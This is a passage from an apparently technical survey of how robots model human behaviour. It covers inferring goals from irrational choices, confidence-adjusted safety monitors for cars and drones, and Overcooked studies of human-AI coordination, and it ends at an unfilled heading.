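A simulated assistant used these estimates to choose between doing nothing, giving a reminder and suggesting an action, which carried a higher penalty. It rarely intervened when φ was 0.3 or less. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on suggestions, because the person would probably forget a reminder straight away.

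All the people were simulated, and they forgot in exactly the way the robot assumed. The robot also knew the maze and what the people had seen. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic behaviour.

### The same behaviour can fit different goals

The models in this section try to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot do this. They treat behaviour as the output of a planner, which covers all of a person's reasoning and biases:

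policy = planner(reward)

For any reward at all, some planner turns it into the behaviour the robot sees. The person who always takes route A could fit any of these descriptions:

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| A short walk | Sticks to a habit, even a poor one |
| To take route A, perhaps because they like the view | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | Always acts in the same fixed way |
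| As long a walk as possible | Mistakes the goal for its opposite, then sticks to a habit |

Watching the person in more situations doesn't settle which description is right, because each description can be extended to cover them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle it either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. The program for "They want to do exactly what they do" is little longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the last row of the table, also adds very little length.

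They also argue that a realistic description must be longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. This claim is a conjecture, but the results about reversed goals don't depend on it. They cannot rule out that a robot pursuing a goal that merely fits the behaviour would cause an outcome at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She would make the same call whether she wanted to win and was relying on the odds, or wanted to flatter Bob by losing and believed from his confidence that he had those cards.

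The objection matters less for a robot that only needs to keep out of someone's way. It can predict that the person will take route A tomorrow without identifying the reason. The reason matters if the robot is meant to help, because someone with a bad habit might welcome directions to route B and someone who likes the view would not. It also matters in new situations. If the city closes route A, the two people may choose different replacements.

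### What extra assumptions and data can do

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, because people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and a designer can build such assumptions into a robot.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to infer people's biases in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but a noisy-rational model cannot rule out that the student overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person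 is close to optimal or that the robot already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah et al., 2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases plan, then used it to infer their rewards from their behavior. Learning the bias gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. For now, the paper recommends combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

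If the robot considers only a short list of possible biases, ordinary data can help it choose between them. In Kwon and colleagues' studies, choosing the stable tower is consistent with valuing rewards nonlinearly and judging probabilities accurately, but gambling on 25 points is not. The two studies used different tasks, so giving one group of people both choices would be a more direct test.

A bias that the robot knows about can even make people easier to understand. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone choosing a direction near a dangerous hole, with rewards on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the robot learns nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they like better.

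Knowing that a situation tends to bring out a bias isn't enough, though, because some people avoid it. In the laboratory cup study, people chose the unstable tower in a quarter of trials. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI systems with human feedback, warns against giving less weight to every response in such a situation, because this also discounts the people who got it right.

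The robot can also act to find out more. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees which options a person chooses but not how well they turn out. Suppose a tool works 80% of the time, but its user notices only half of the successes. The user's choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose tool works 40% of the time, provided both start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way. The paper proves that no amount of watching can tell the two people apart.

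They also prove that an observer can detect one kind of confirmation bias, in which people discount the failures of an option they already trust. The observer makes that option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. This test doesn't work for the user who misses half the successes, because that person sees every failure correctly. The observer must also cause the failures, which could be dangerous with a car or a heavy robot arm.

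A gentler approach is for the robot to tell the person what it has inferred. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives the noisy-rational model a separate β for each aspect of a task, since people pay more attention to some aspects than others. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep the cup level but pay no attention to whether it passes over a laptop. The robot cannot tell whether they don't mind the risk or weren't thinking about it, so it explains in words what it has inferred they want, and they can correct it with another demonstration. This works only if people recognise the mistake, and the student who underestimated the paper might well confirm that two weeks is enough.

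## Can a robot relax the worst-case assumption and stay safe?

A robot could use a model of a person to decide which of the person's possible actions it can stop guarding against. It would wait less and come closer to the person while the model predicted well, and return to full caution when the model began to fail. But the robot has no safety guarantee against the actions it ignores. Its safety then depends on how rarely people take those actions and how quickly it detects them.

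### Measuring confidence in the model

Fisac and colleagues' drone, which uses β to measure confidence in its model, keeps a probability for each of about ten values. After every movement the person makes, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

new P(β) ∝ P(action | β) × old P(β)

In an invented example, β can only be 0 or 5, and a step towards the person's likely goal is worth 1 unit more to them than a step away. Someone with β = 5 steps away 0.67% of the time, and someone with β = 0 does so half the time. If the drone initially assigns a 99% probability to β = 5, its forecast changes a lot after the person takes one step away.

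| | Before | After one step away |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that β = 5 | 99% | 57% |
| Probability that β = 0 | 1% | 43% |
| Forecast chance that the next step is also away | 1.2% | 22% |

The forecast now covers more of the room, so the drone has to keep further from the person. The drone also regains confidence more slowly than it loses it. A step away divides the odds on β = 5 by about 75, while a step in the expected direction only doubles them. The person therefore has to take more than six expected steps to restore the odds after one step away.

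A long run of ordinary behaviour causes the opposite problem. From even odds, 20 expected steps in a row raise the odds on β = 5 to more than 900,000 to 1. After three surprising steps, the drone would still assign the higher probability to 5. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities drift back towards equal between observations, so that older evidence counts for less.

The experiment replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people to a simulated drone, which either inferred β or kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill the drone didn't know about, the version that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two. When people headed for a goal missing from the drone's list, the version that inferred β came no closer to them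 than the others did and finished several seconds faster. The recorded walkers could not react to the drone, which matches the paper's assumption that people ignore it.

To save time, the drone's planner treats the risk at the most dangerous moment of a plan as the risk of the whole plan. This ignores how risk can build up from one moment to the next, so a plan that meets the 1% limit can have a higher than 1% chance of collision. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic, and rely on the drone to replan as its forecasts improve.

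### A monitor that shrinks the unsafe set

A robot that assumes people ignore it can't expect anyone to make room. Tian and colleagues therefore combine the confidence estimate with a leader-follower game, and use both to adjust a worst-case safety monitor for cars. The human driver may be a follower, who adapts to the robot car's path, or a leader, who expects the robot to adapt. The monitor repeats these steps as the cars move:

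1. It works out how the driver would behave in each role.
2. It compares the driver's recent movements with both predictions, and updates its probabilities for the role and for three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20).
3. It forecasts the driver's next 2 seconds, averaging over those probabilities, and drops every trajectory with a probability of 0.1% or less.
4. It finds the strongest braking, acceleration and steering in the trajectories that remain, and guards against everything within those limits.
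5. It looks up the matching unsafe set in a collection computed in advance.

Suppose the monitor considers 100 trajectories. If β is close to zero, each has a probability of about 1%, so the monitor drops none of them and the unsafe set stays at its full size. If β is 20, a trajectory worth 1 unit less than the best one is almost 500 million times less likely, and the monitor drops it. The forecast averages over the possible values of β, so even a 10% chance that β is close to zero adds about 0.1% to each trajectory's probability. The monitor therefore drops few trajectories until the probability that its model fits is at least 90%.

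Tian and colleagues tested the monitor with three types of simulated driver: one who played the game well, one who played it noisily, and one who held the same controls throughout, as a distracted driver might. The robot's planner always assumed that the driver would follow. The table shows how often the monitor overrode the planner, averaged over 20 runs.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full unsafe set | Roundabout, adjusted set | Highway, full unsafe set | Highway, adjusted set |
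|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Holds constant controls | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The paper defines these figures as time steps per run, but describes the fall from 23.3 to 4.7 as about 20% fewer activations. The fall is 80% if the figures are time steps, or about 19 percentage points if they are percentages of each run. Either way, the monitor intervened about a fifth as often as before with the most cooperative drivers, and almost as often as before with the distracted ones. The robot's reward at the roundabout rose by 28% with the cooperative drivers and hardly changed with the distracted ones.

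No run ended in a collision, but 20 runs can't rule out a serious risk. Even if the true collision rate were 14%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 20 runs. The favourable results also come from simulated drivers who followed the same kind of game as the monitor's model, so the monitor only had to recognise behaviour that its model already covered.

Tian and colleagues also tested the method on the roundabout with each part removed in turn. Without the confidence estimate, the monitor relied entirely on the game, and the collision rate with distracted drivers was 25. The paper defines this figure as a number of interactions but discusses it as a percentage. If it is a percentage and this test also had 20 runs, there were five collisions. Without the game, the monitor's model assumed that drivers would ignore the robot. There were no collisions, but overrides with cooperative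 drivers went back up to 24.7, because the monitor treated their responses to the robot as evidence that its model was wrong. The game therefore accounts for the gain in efficiency, and the confidence estimate prevents the collisions that result from relying on the game alone.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Tian and colleagues tested their method on 200 interactions between pairs of cars from recorded traffic. They labelled one car in each pair the robot and replayed both cars' movements. They compared the adjusted unsafe set with the full set and with the smallest set their method could produce, which they calculated from what the other driver went on to do.

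The adjusted set was much closer in size to the smallest set than the full set was, and the recorded drivers entered it less often. Tian and colleagues conclude that even the smallest set is more cautious than real drivers.

The replay measures caution, though, and can't show whether an override would have prevented a crash or caused one. Neither car could respond to anything the monitor did, and the replay stopped as soon as the "robot" car entered the set under test. The adjusted set was larger than the smallest set on average, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign that the monitor is still protective. But in some cases the monitor may have dropped the action that the driver then took.

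### Planning for what the robot will learn

Tian and colleagues' monitor calculates the unsafe set on the assumption that no new information about the driver will arrive. A belief-space safety filter also accounts for the information the robot is about to gain. Suppose someone at the roadside is either a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8. If their first movements will show which, an approaching car can keep going as long as it will still have time to stop after observing those movements.

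The filter computes the unsafe set for every combination of the robot's beliefs and the positions and speeds of the robot and the person. In this example, it guards against everything a pedestrian could do if the robot puts at least a 20% probability on the person being a pedestrian, and it applies the same rule to a Segway rider.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) reports 1,000 simulated encounters between a car with this filter and a pedestrian crossing the road. The problem has 18 variables, far too many to solve on a grid, so a neural network approximates the solution. The simulated pedestrian had learned to make the car fail by causing a collision or forcing it off the road.

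| Filter | Runs without a failure | Runs in which the car finished its task within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the robot's beliefs | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Uses positions and speeds only | 77.7% | 37.6% |

The filter that guards against more actions failed more often. This is possible because both filters are learned approximations, so neither has the guarantee that an exact worst-case solution would provide. The result suggests that including beliefs makes a learned filter work better, but it doesn't show that worst-case reasoning is less safe in principle.

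The simulated person also learned to mislead the car by moving in a way that fit both a pedestrian and a Segway rider. This kept the car's belief split almost evenly between the two and delayed its decision.

Hu then examined when the filter fails. In 20,000 further runs, it failed 438 times. The car's inference about the person was wrong in 475 runs, and the filter failed in 338 of those. The failure rate was therefore 71% when the inference was wrong and about 0.5% when it was right.

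Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the starting situation, whether the inference would be correct. When the filter was used only in starting situations the classifier accepted, failures fell to 107 in 20,000 runs, and the inference was wrong in 101 of those failures. Hu could statistically certify a safety rate of 99.21%, up from 97.34%. The classifier rejects about 5% of starting situations, and in those the car must use a more cautious filter or hand over control.

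The certificate covers only people who behave like the one simulated opponent. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures, which is plausible, but the certificate doesn't prove it. The calculation also assumes that the filter doesn't change the mix of encounters the car has. Conformal margins rely on the same assumption, which can fail when people react to a robot.

### Assuming that people will brake

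A robot can relax the worst-case assumption without estimating anything about the individual. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) assumes that people may do anything until they can no longer be sure of avoiding a crash, and will then brake. Before each action, a safety monitor checks whether the robot could still brake to a stop without a collision, provided the other driver brakes at least half as hard and doesn't steer too sharply. If not, the monitor brakes immediately. The designer can choose other emergency actions, such as pulling over on a highway or clearing an intersection before stopping.

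Inala and colleagues paired the monitor with a planner that ignored people. With simulated people, the robot never collided and took only slightly longer than it did without the monitor. They then had 18 people control the other car with a keyboard, and there were some collisions. These participants had been asked to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot. A more cautious planner, which assumed the other car would hold its speed, was somewhat safer but much slower.

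The researchers had chosen the monitor's settings to suit the simulated people, who automatically moved away from the robot. They say that more conservative settings, tuned to data from real drivers, could ensure safety. That may be true, but the study shows that a perfect record with simulated people is weak evidence of safety with real ones. Driving with a keyboard is clumsy, which may also have made some crashes more likely.

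### People who take no care around the robot

Some people won't brake, because they haven't seen the robot or expect it to avoid them. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, give their robot two models of a person. A "concerned" person trades off reaching their goal against staying away from the robot, while an "unconcerned" person considers only the goal. The robot compares each movement with what both kinds of person would do. (The paper uses the letter β for this yes-or-no variable, which is different from the rationality coefficient.)

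With the paper's settings, the robot assumes that people follow their plan half the time and otherwise pick one of 25 movements at random. Under a given model, the movement that fits the plan has a probability of 52%, and each other movement has a probability of 2%. If the person makes a movement that fits only the unconcerned model, the odds on that model rise 26-fold, which would take the robot from 50% to 96% sure in one observation. When both models predict the same movement, for example because the robot is still far away, observing it doesn't change the odds.

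A person who ignores the robot can be easier to predict, because they just head for their goal. Once the robot had identified someone as unconcerned in this way, its forecast of their movement narrowed. But the robot then has to do all the avoiding. In a trial with a real wheeled robot and a person walking towards it, the robot's score for deviating from its ideal path was 62% higher when the person was unconcerned. The score adds up the robot's squared distance from its goal over time, so delay also raises it.

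The robot replanned only twice a second and accepted a collision risk of up to 5% at each step. It was also given the person's goal, how they weighed that goal against safety, and how far ahead they looked. The paper reports one result for each kind of person, so the trial shows that the method can run on a robot, but not how often the robot would misjudge someone.

### What people learn from a cautious robot

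People may also change their behaviour from one encounter to the next. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical model of people who repeatedly meet robots built for the worst case. In each encounter, a person is either conservative or aggressive, while the robot is always conservative. People gradually switch to whichever behaviour has benefited them more, ignoring the small risk of a crash. Zhang and colleagues prove that all the people in the model eventually become aggressive, because aggression always gains them more against a robot that gives way.

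Whether this makes the roads more dangerous depends on the situation. The table shows what happens when the robot is conservative.

| Typical situation | Person's reward if conservative | Person's reward if aggressive | Risk if person is conservative | Risk if person is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 65.5 | 96.8 | 0.078% | 0.109% |
| Narrow road with hazards such as falling rocks | 53.5 | 68.7 | 0.147% | 0.134% |
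| Lane change | 60.3 | 95.3 | 0.058% | 0.073% |
| High-speed lane change | 56.1 | 88.2 | 0.057% | 0.044% |

As people learn to push ahead, the risk rises by 40% at the stop sign and 26% in the ordinary lane change. It falls in the other two situations, where slowing down or negotiating who goes first is dangerous. All the figures come from one simulated narrow road, which the researchers adjusted to represent each situation. When a human driver pushes ahead there, the robot has to move onto gravel to keep its safety distance, and it may crash there. A monitor that checks only for collisions between the cars would miss this danger.

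Zhang and colleagues propose that robots should sometimes refuse to give way. At the stop sign, a conservative person who meets an aggressive robot scores 17.9, while an aggressive person scores −69.2. By these figures, a person scores higher by driving conservatively when robots give way less than about 74% of the time. If everyone then drove conservatively, the risk would be about 0.086%, lower than with robots that always give way.

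No people took part in the study, and real drivers may care more about crashing than the model assumes. Some experiments do support the idea that people take advantage of cautious robots. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' hallway study, for example, some people held their ground because they expected the robot to back down. But having a robot push ahead in a quarter of its encounters is risky, because sometimes the other driver won't have seen it.

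Robots that adjust their caution may be open to a similar tactic. Tian and colleagues' monitor returns to full caution when a driver's behavior stops fitting its model, so a driver who wants to go first could pretend to be distracted. None of the tests described here checked whether real people do this, although Hu's simulated opponent learned to manipulate the car's estimates.

### When behaviour changes suddenly

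In Tian and colleagues' simulations, the distracted drivers held the same controls throughout, so the monitor could detect before the cars came close that these drivers didn't fit its model. A driver who slows down to let the robot in and then looks at a phone is a harder case, because the mismatch may not appear until the cars are already close.

The robot on a line from the earlier stopping example shows the danger of relaxing the assumption. It had to start reacting at 2.35 metres to allow for a person walking towards it. If it infers from the person's behaviour that they will move at no more than 0.5 metres per second, it can wait until they are 1.25 metres apart before it reacts. But if the person sets off towards it at full walking speed just as the gap reaches that distance, they touch after 0.48 seconds, before the robot's half-second reaction time is up.

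Returning to the full unsafe set at that moment doesn't help, because the robot is already well inside it. A monitor that adjusts the level of caution can restore the guarantee only if it detects the change before the robot enters the set.

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) shows how to calculate, before the robot meets anyone, how long detection could take. The method treats the robot's estimate and the person's position as parts of the state, and the person's actions as the controls that change both. Reachability analysis then gives the shortest and longest times the robot could take to learn something.

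In *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy (2022) applies this to a robot that infers β while someone walks through a bookshop at 0.6 metres per second. Starting from even odds, the robot needs at least 0.9 to 2.72 seconds to detect that its model is wrong, depending on where the person is. It observes the person about every 0.45 seconds, so detection takes at least two to six observations. In 2.72 seconds, the person walks 1.6 metres. These minimum times assume that the person's movements contradict the model as clearly as possible. A faster sensor might shorten them, but a robot already confident in its model would usually take longer.

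A robot can also use the same calculation to decide how long to wait before relaxing the worst-case assumption. In another of Bajcsy's simulations, a robot car turns left at an intersection while an oncoming driver either goes straight or turns. The robot guards against both possibilities at first and then commits to one. The table shows the results when the robot initially considers both equally likely. A negative gap means the cars overlapped.

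| When the robot commits | Average smallest gap between the cars | Average distance left to the robot's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.73 m | 6.88 m |
| After 0.33 seconds, a rule of thumb | −0.76 m | 6.10 m |
| After the longest time it could need to learn | 0.55 m | 3.42 m |

Waiting for the calculated time got the robot much closer to its goal than always guarding against both of the driver's possible goals, with a little less clearance. The clearance varied a lot between runs, so the averages don't rule out individual collisions. The calculation also assumes that the driver has one of two goals and keeps it, so a driver who starts to turn and then changes their mind after the robot has committed is still a danger.

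Supporters of the adaptive approach can reply that a robot is exposed to such changes only briefly. Suppose a merge leaves the robot exposed for 3 seconds, and drivers unexpectedly stop paying attention once every ten minutes on average. This would happen during about 0.5% of merges, and many of those drivers would look up again in time. Still, a car that merges 20 times a day would encounter one such lapse about every ten days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of these lapses end in a crash, which none of these studies measured.

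### An experiment that would settle it

The deciding test must involve real people who cooperate with a robot and then stop cooperating. In a driving simulator, participants could merge with a robot car many times. In randomly chosen merges, a task on a second screen would distract them after they had begun to make room. The experimenters would trigger the task when the robot was already inside the full unsafe set, because the adaptive monitor's guarantee no longer holds there.

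Each participant would meet a robot with the same planner and one of three monitors: the full worst-case monitor, one that adjusts its caution, or one that always relies on the game. The full monitor would keep its robot out of most of these situations, so the distractions in that condition would have to come at the matching stage of the merge. The researchers would fix every setting in advance, using data from other people, to avoid the problem that Inala and colleagues ran into. Participants would also need to return over several days, with a reward for reaching their destination quickly, to give them time and reason to learn how to exploit the robot.

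To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these distractions leads to a collision, the study would need about 3,000 distractions without a collision for each monitor, or 30 from each of 100 people. If the adaptive robot met this standard and still merged faster than the worst-case robot on the last day, the results would strongly support relaxing the assumption in traffic like that in the simulator. If its collisions clustered in the second or two before its confidence fell, designers would have to limit how far it may go into the full unsafe set, and it would lose some of its efficiency advantage.

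## Does a more accurate human model make a better robot partner?

A better prediction helps a robot only if it changes what the robot does. In the merging example from the partner view, merging ahead is worthwhile if the driver is more than about 94.5% likely to brake. If the true chance is 99%, a robot whose model estimates 96% still merges ahead, as it would with a perfect model. But if the true chance is 96%, a model that estimates 94% makes the robot merge behind and lose 1.6 points on average, even though this model's error is smaller.

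Designers also have to decide whether accuracy should come from assumptions about people or from data alone. A theory-of-mind model, like those in the partner view, explains a person's actions by their goals and beliefs, so the robot has only a few parameters to learn. A black-box model is a neural network fitted to recorded behaviour, with no assumptions about why people act.

### Learning to merge in front of someone

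In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared these approaches on a simulated three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the robot car's lane and the lane to its right, so it has to move left while another driver comes up from behind. The robot scores highest by merging in front of the driver, who will make room. It can also let the driver pass first, but that is slower.

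The simulated driver knows the robot's plan and chooses the best response over the next five time steps. The driver's reward covers making progress, driving smoothly, keeping to a lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other cars. Five robots learned to deal with this driver:

| Robot | What it learns | Source of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | The weights in the driver's reward | The driver near a car that holds its speed | Merged in front from the start |
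| Black box, recorded data | To predict the driver's actions | The same | Stayed behind |
| Black box, own experience | To predict the driver's actions | Its own encounters, with regular retraining | Stayed behind |
| Black box, ideal data | To predict the driver's actions | Its own encounters, plus examples of the best robot policy | Caught up, with about ten times as much data |
| Model-free | Which of its own actions earn the most reward | Trial and error | Did far worse, even with several orders of magnitude more data |

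Before the comparison, the researchers trained the first four robots on recordings of the driver alone on the road, so their networks learned that the driver's movements don't depend on the robot. The theory-of-mind robot had the same recordings, but its model already assumed that the driver wants to avoid other cars, so it predicted that the driver would make room.

The theory-of-mind robot had a large built-in advantage because its model used the same reward terms and planning method as the simulated driver. The paper is also inconsistent about the robot with ideal data. The main text says this robot matched the theory-of-mind robot, but a caption says that on average it still waited for the driver to pass.

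### Why experience did not help

The third robot kept collecting data and retraining, but it never improved. The merging example shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot estimates a 27% chance that the driver will brake if the robot merges ahead, when the true chance is 98%. By that estimate, merging ahead would lose it about 70 points on average, so it merges behind. After 1,000 merges, all its data comes from merging behind, so its estimate for merging ahead is still 27%.

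To escape, the robot has to try something it expects to go badly. Each attempt will earn about 8 points on average if its estimate is wrong, but most attempts will end in a crash if the estimate is right, and the robot can't tell which without trying. The ideal data solved the problem in the simulation, but collecting it requires already knowing how the driver responds. Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people merging around each other could sometimes be used instead. A robot could also probe gently, like the cars that edged towards a lane to see whether a driver would ease off.

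A theory-of-mind robot can have the same problem. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that if theirs had started with different weights and its data had contained no reactions to the robot, it would have done no better than the black-box robots that stayed behind.

### Drivers who break the assumptions

The researchers then changed the simulated driver in eight ways, so that the theory-of-mind model was wrong. A short-sighted driver planned only one step ahead. A panicking driver could accelerate and turn only half as hard as before, and stopped abruptly if another car came within two car lengths behind it. An aggressive driver tried to be just in front of the robot. The others included drivers that had blind spots or swerved away at the slightest sign that the robot was turning towards their lane.

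The theory-of-mind robot still did better at first with all of these drivers. The black-box robots caught up in most cases once they had enough data, but didn't overtake it. The theory-of-mind robot also did better when the researchers trained every model on the original driver and then switched to a changed driver without retraining.

But the theory-of-mind robot often did well without predicting the driver correctly. The short-sighted and panicking drivers went more slowly than the original driver, so the robot could merge in front of them more easily. With the aggressive driver, the model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down to let the robot in. This error happened to compensate for the robot's planner, which planned only a few steps ahead.

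The two errors can cancel out. Suppose the robot loses 3 points over the next five steps if it merges in front of an aggressive driver, because of hard braking and close passes, but gains 8 points later because it avoids being stuck behind the trucks.

| Human model | Planner's estimate over five steps | Decision | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −3 | Wait | 0 |
| Wrongly expects the driver to slow down | +1 | Merge in front | +5 |

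A planner that looked further ahead would also merge if it used the accurate model. If the later gain were only 2 points, the same wrong prediction would leave the robot 1 point worse off. The high scores show that one wrong model worked well with one short-sighted planner, in a task where merging in front was usually the right choice. They are therefore weak evidence that the theory-of-mind model describes drivers correctly.

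The size of the advantage also depends on the task. In an earlier version of the study, the robot came up behind a driver to get them to change lanes, and almost any wrong prediction still led to the right plan. Swamy and colleagues designed the merge so that predicting the driver's reaction would matter. They expect that, in general, black-box models will eventually do better given enough of the right data.

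### Accuracy where the outcome depends on it

Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that designers should focus on modelling the aspects of human behaviour that most affect an interaction's success, by which they mean safety, performance and human satisfaction. A robot that helps someone make tea may need to know how quickly the person will understand its movements, but it doesn't need a model of their limbs, because the person can handle the objects however they like. A robot that hands over plates from a dish rack does need to know how people move their arms.

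One proposed thought experiment for finding out what matters on the road is to imagine that models of drivers control all the cars around you. The question is how much the designer could simplify those models before your drive turned out differently.

A robot car that only has to follow another car might manage with quite a crude model of the driver ahead. As long as that driver keeps to normal speeds and braking rates, a more accurate model would probably make no noticeable difference. But real drivers sometimes react late or brake very hard, and a robot whose model leaves this out will follow too closely. It may be enough for the model to include these rare, extreme movements with the right probabilities, without explaining why they happen.

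Merging requires much more. The model drivers would need consistent goals. They would have to signal their next move, with an indicator or by drifting towards one side of the lane, and respond to your signals as local norms require. Markkula and Dogar present this list as a hypothesis and say it leaves out the mistakes that drivers make while merging.

They also warn that a machine-learned model may predict most movements well and still miss the few that decide the outcome. Suppose a model predicts 99% of a driver's movements correctly, but its errors all fall in the second when the driver decides whether to yield. It would be of little use for merging. Until researchers know which behaviour matters, they can't tell whether a learned model is good enough.

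The paper reports no experiments, so its argument is a guide to research, not a finding. Researchers can test it by removing parts of a model and seeing what gets worse, as in Tian and colleagues' simulations, where the game improved efficiency and the confidence estimate prevented collisions. Kwon and colleagues' cup-stacking study also fits the argument, because its two models predicted different towers and so sent the robot arm to different cups. Swamy and colleagues' results complicate the argument, because which errors matter depends on the robot's planner as well as on the person. A designer who improves the planner may therefore have to reassess which errors matter.

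### Overcooked with real people

Much of the evidence from real people comes from a simplified version of Overcooked, the cooking game that Laidlaw and Dragan used. Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) to test whether an AI partner needs a human model. Players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it for 20 points.

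At the time, the standard way to train a game-playing AI agent was self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In a similar cooperative game, an agent that expects 8 points gets 1 because its partner doesn't make the best move, which its plan relied on.

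The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a neural network, a simple black-box human model, to copy the players in half of the recordings, and then trained an agent to work with it. Sixty people each played with only one agent, either this one, one trained by self-play, or one trained in a group of AI agents. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. It did better than both of the others in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two.

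In those two kitchens, the network imitated human play poorly, which suggests that accuracy matters. But the kitchens also differed in other ways, and the researchers offer this explanation only as speculation.

In the same study, some methods coped better than others with an inaccurate human model. A planner did well when it had an exact model of its simulated partner, but got stuck in loops when it used a model built from the other half of the recordings. The agent that had learned by trial and error with that same imperfect model still did well. How accurate a human model has to be therefore depends partly on how the robot uses it.

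### Does the partner have to be human?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. Human players do many things that a self-play agent never does, so practising with a copy of them exposes an agent to unfamiliar situations. Perhaps this exposure helped regardless of how realistic the copy was. They thought this unlikely, but later work gives it a lot of support.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting points. They saved a copy of each as a beginner, at a middling level and as an expert, then trained a new agent to work with all 96 copies. In a study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute cooking games. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with an agent trained alongside a model that imitated human play, and people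 also preferred the new agent.

Including beginners among the training partners more than doubled the new agent's deliveries with a simulated human partner, from 4.7 per game when it had trained with experts alone to 10.6. The rival human model was trained on only half of the five games recorded per kitchen, and Carroll and colleagues had about three times as many recordings. The study shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than training with a rough human model, but a good human model might have worked better still.

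In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative explanation more directly by also training an agent on situations that an unfamiliar partner might create. They concluded that failures with new partners in the original game come largely from situations the agent has never practised. If so, success in Overcooked is weak evidence that an agent can work out what someone else is thinking.

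Training with varied partners also has limits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained with partners chosen to use different conventions, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise around the kitchen. In the paper's study of 25 people, teams with this agent scored higher in one kitchen than teams with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). But Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that the same training method never discovered the tomato recipe in a kitchen that also offered tomato soup.

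A skilled agent can also ignore what its partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a partner who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An agent trained with Strouse and colleagues' method added onions anyway, which ruined the soup.

Liang and colleagues compared human and artificial training partners in a study with 80 people, using two kitchens, one with a single recipe and the other with two recipes. They also trained a network that learned a range of playing styles and could generate new partners by blending those styles.

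| Training partners | Team score, one recipe | Team score, two recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Varied artificial partners (the best of three methods) | 76 | 64 |
| A copy of recorded people | 54 | 85 |
| Generated from artificial partners | 81 | 88 |
| Generated from recorded people | 60 | 78 |
| Generated from both | 91 | 93 |

Artificial partners worked better in the simpler kitchen, and the copy of recorded people worked better in the more complex one. This may be because more complicated tasks allow more strategies, making artificial partners more likely to miss the ones people use. The combination scored highest in both kitchens, but with two recipes it was not significantly better than the copy of recorded people alone.

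The most relevant comparison is between the third and last rows, because they differ mainly in the addition of human data. Adding it raised the score by about 10 points in one kitchen and 5 in the other. The researchers don't report whether these gains are statistically significant, and the 5-point gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

### Prediction without human data

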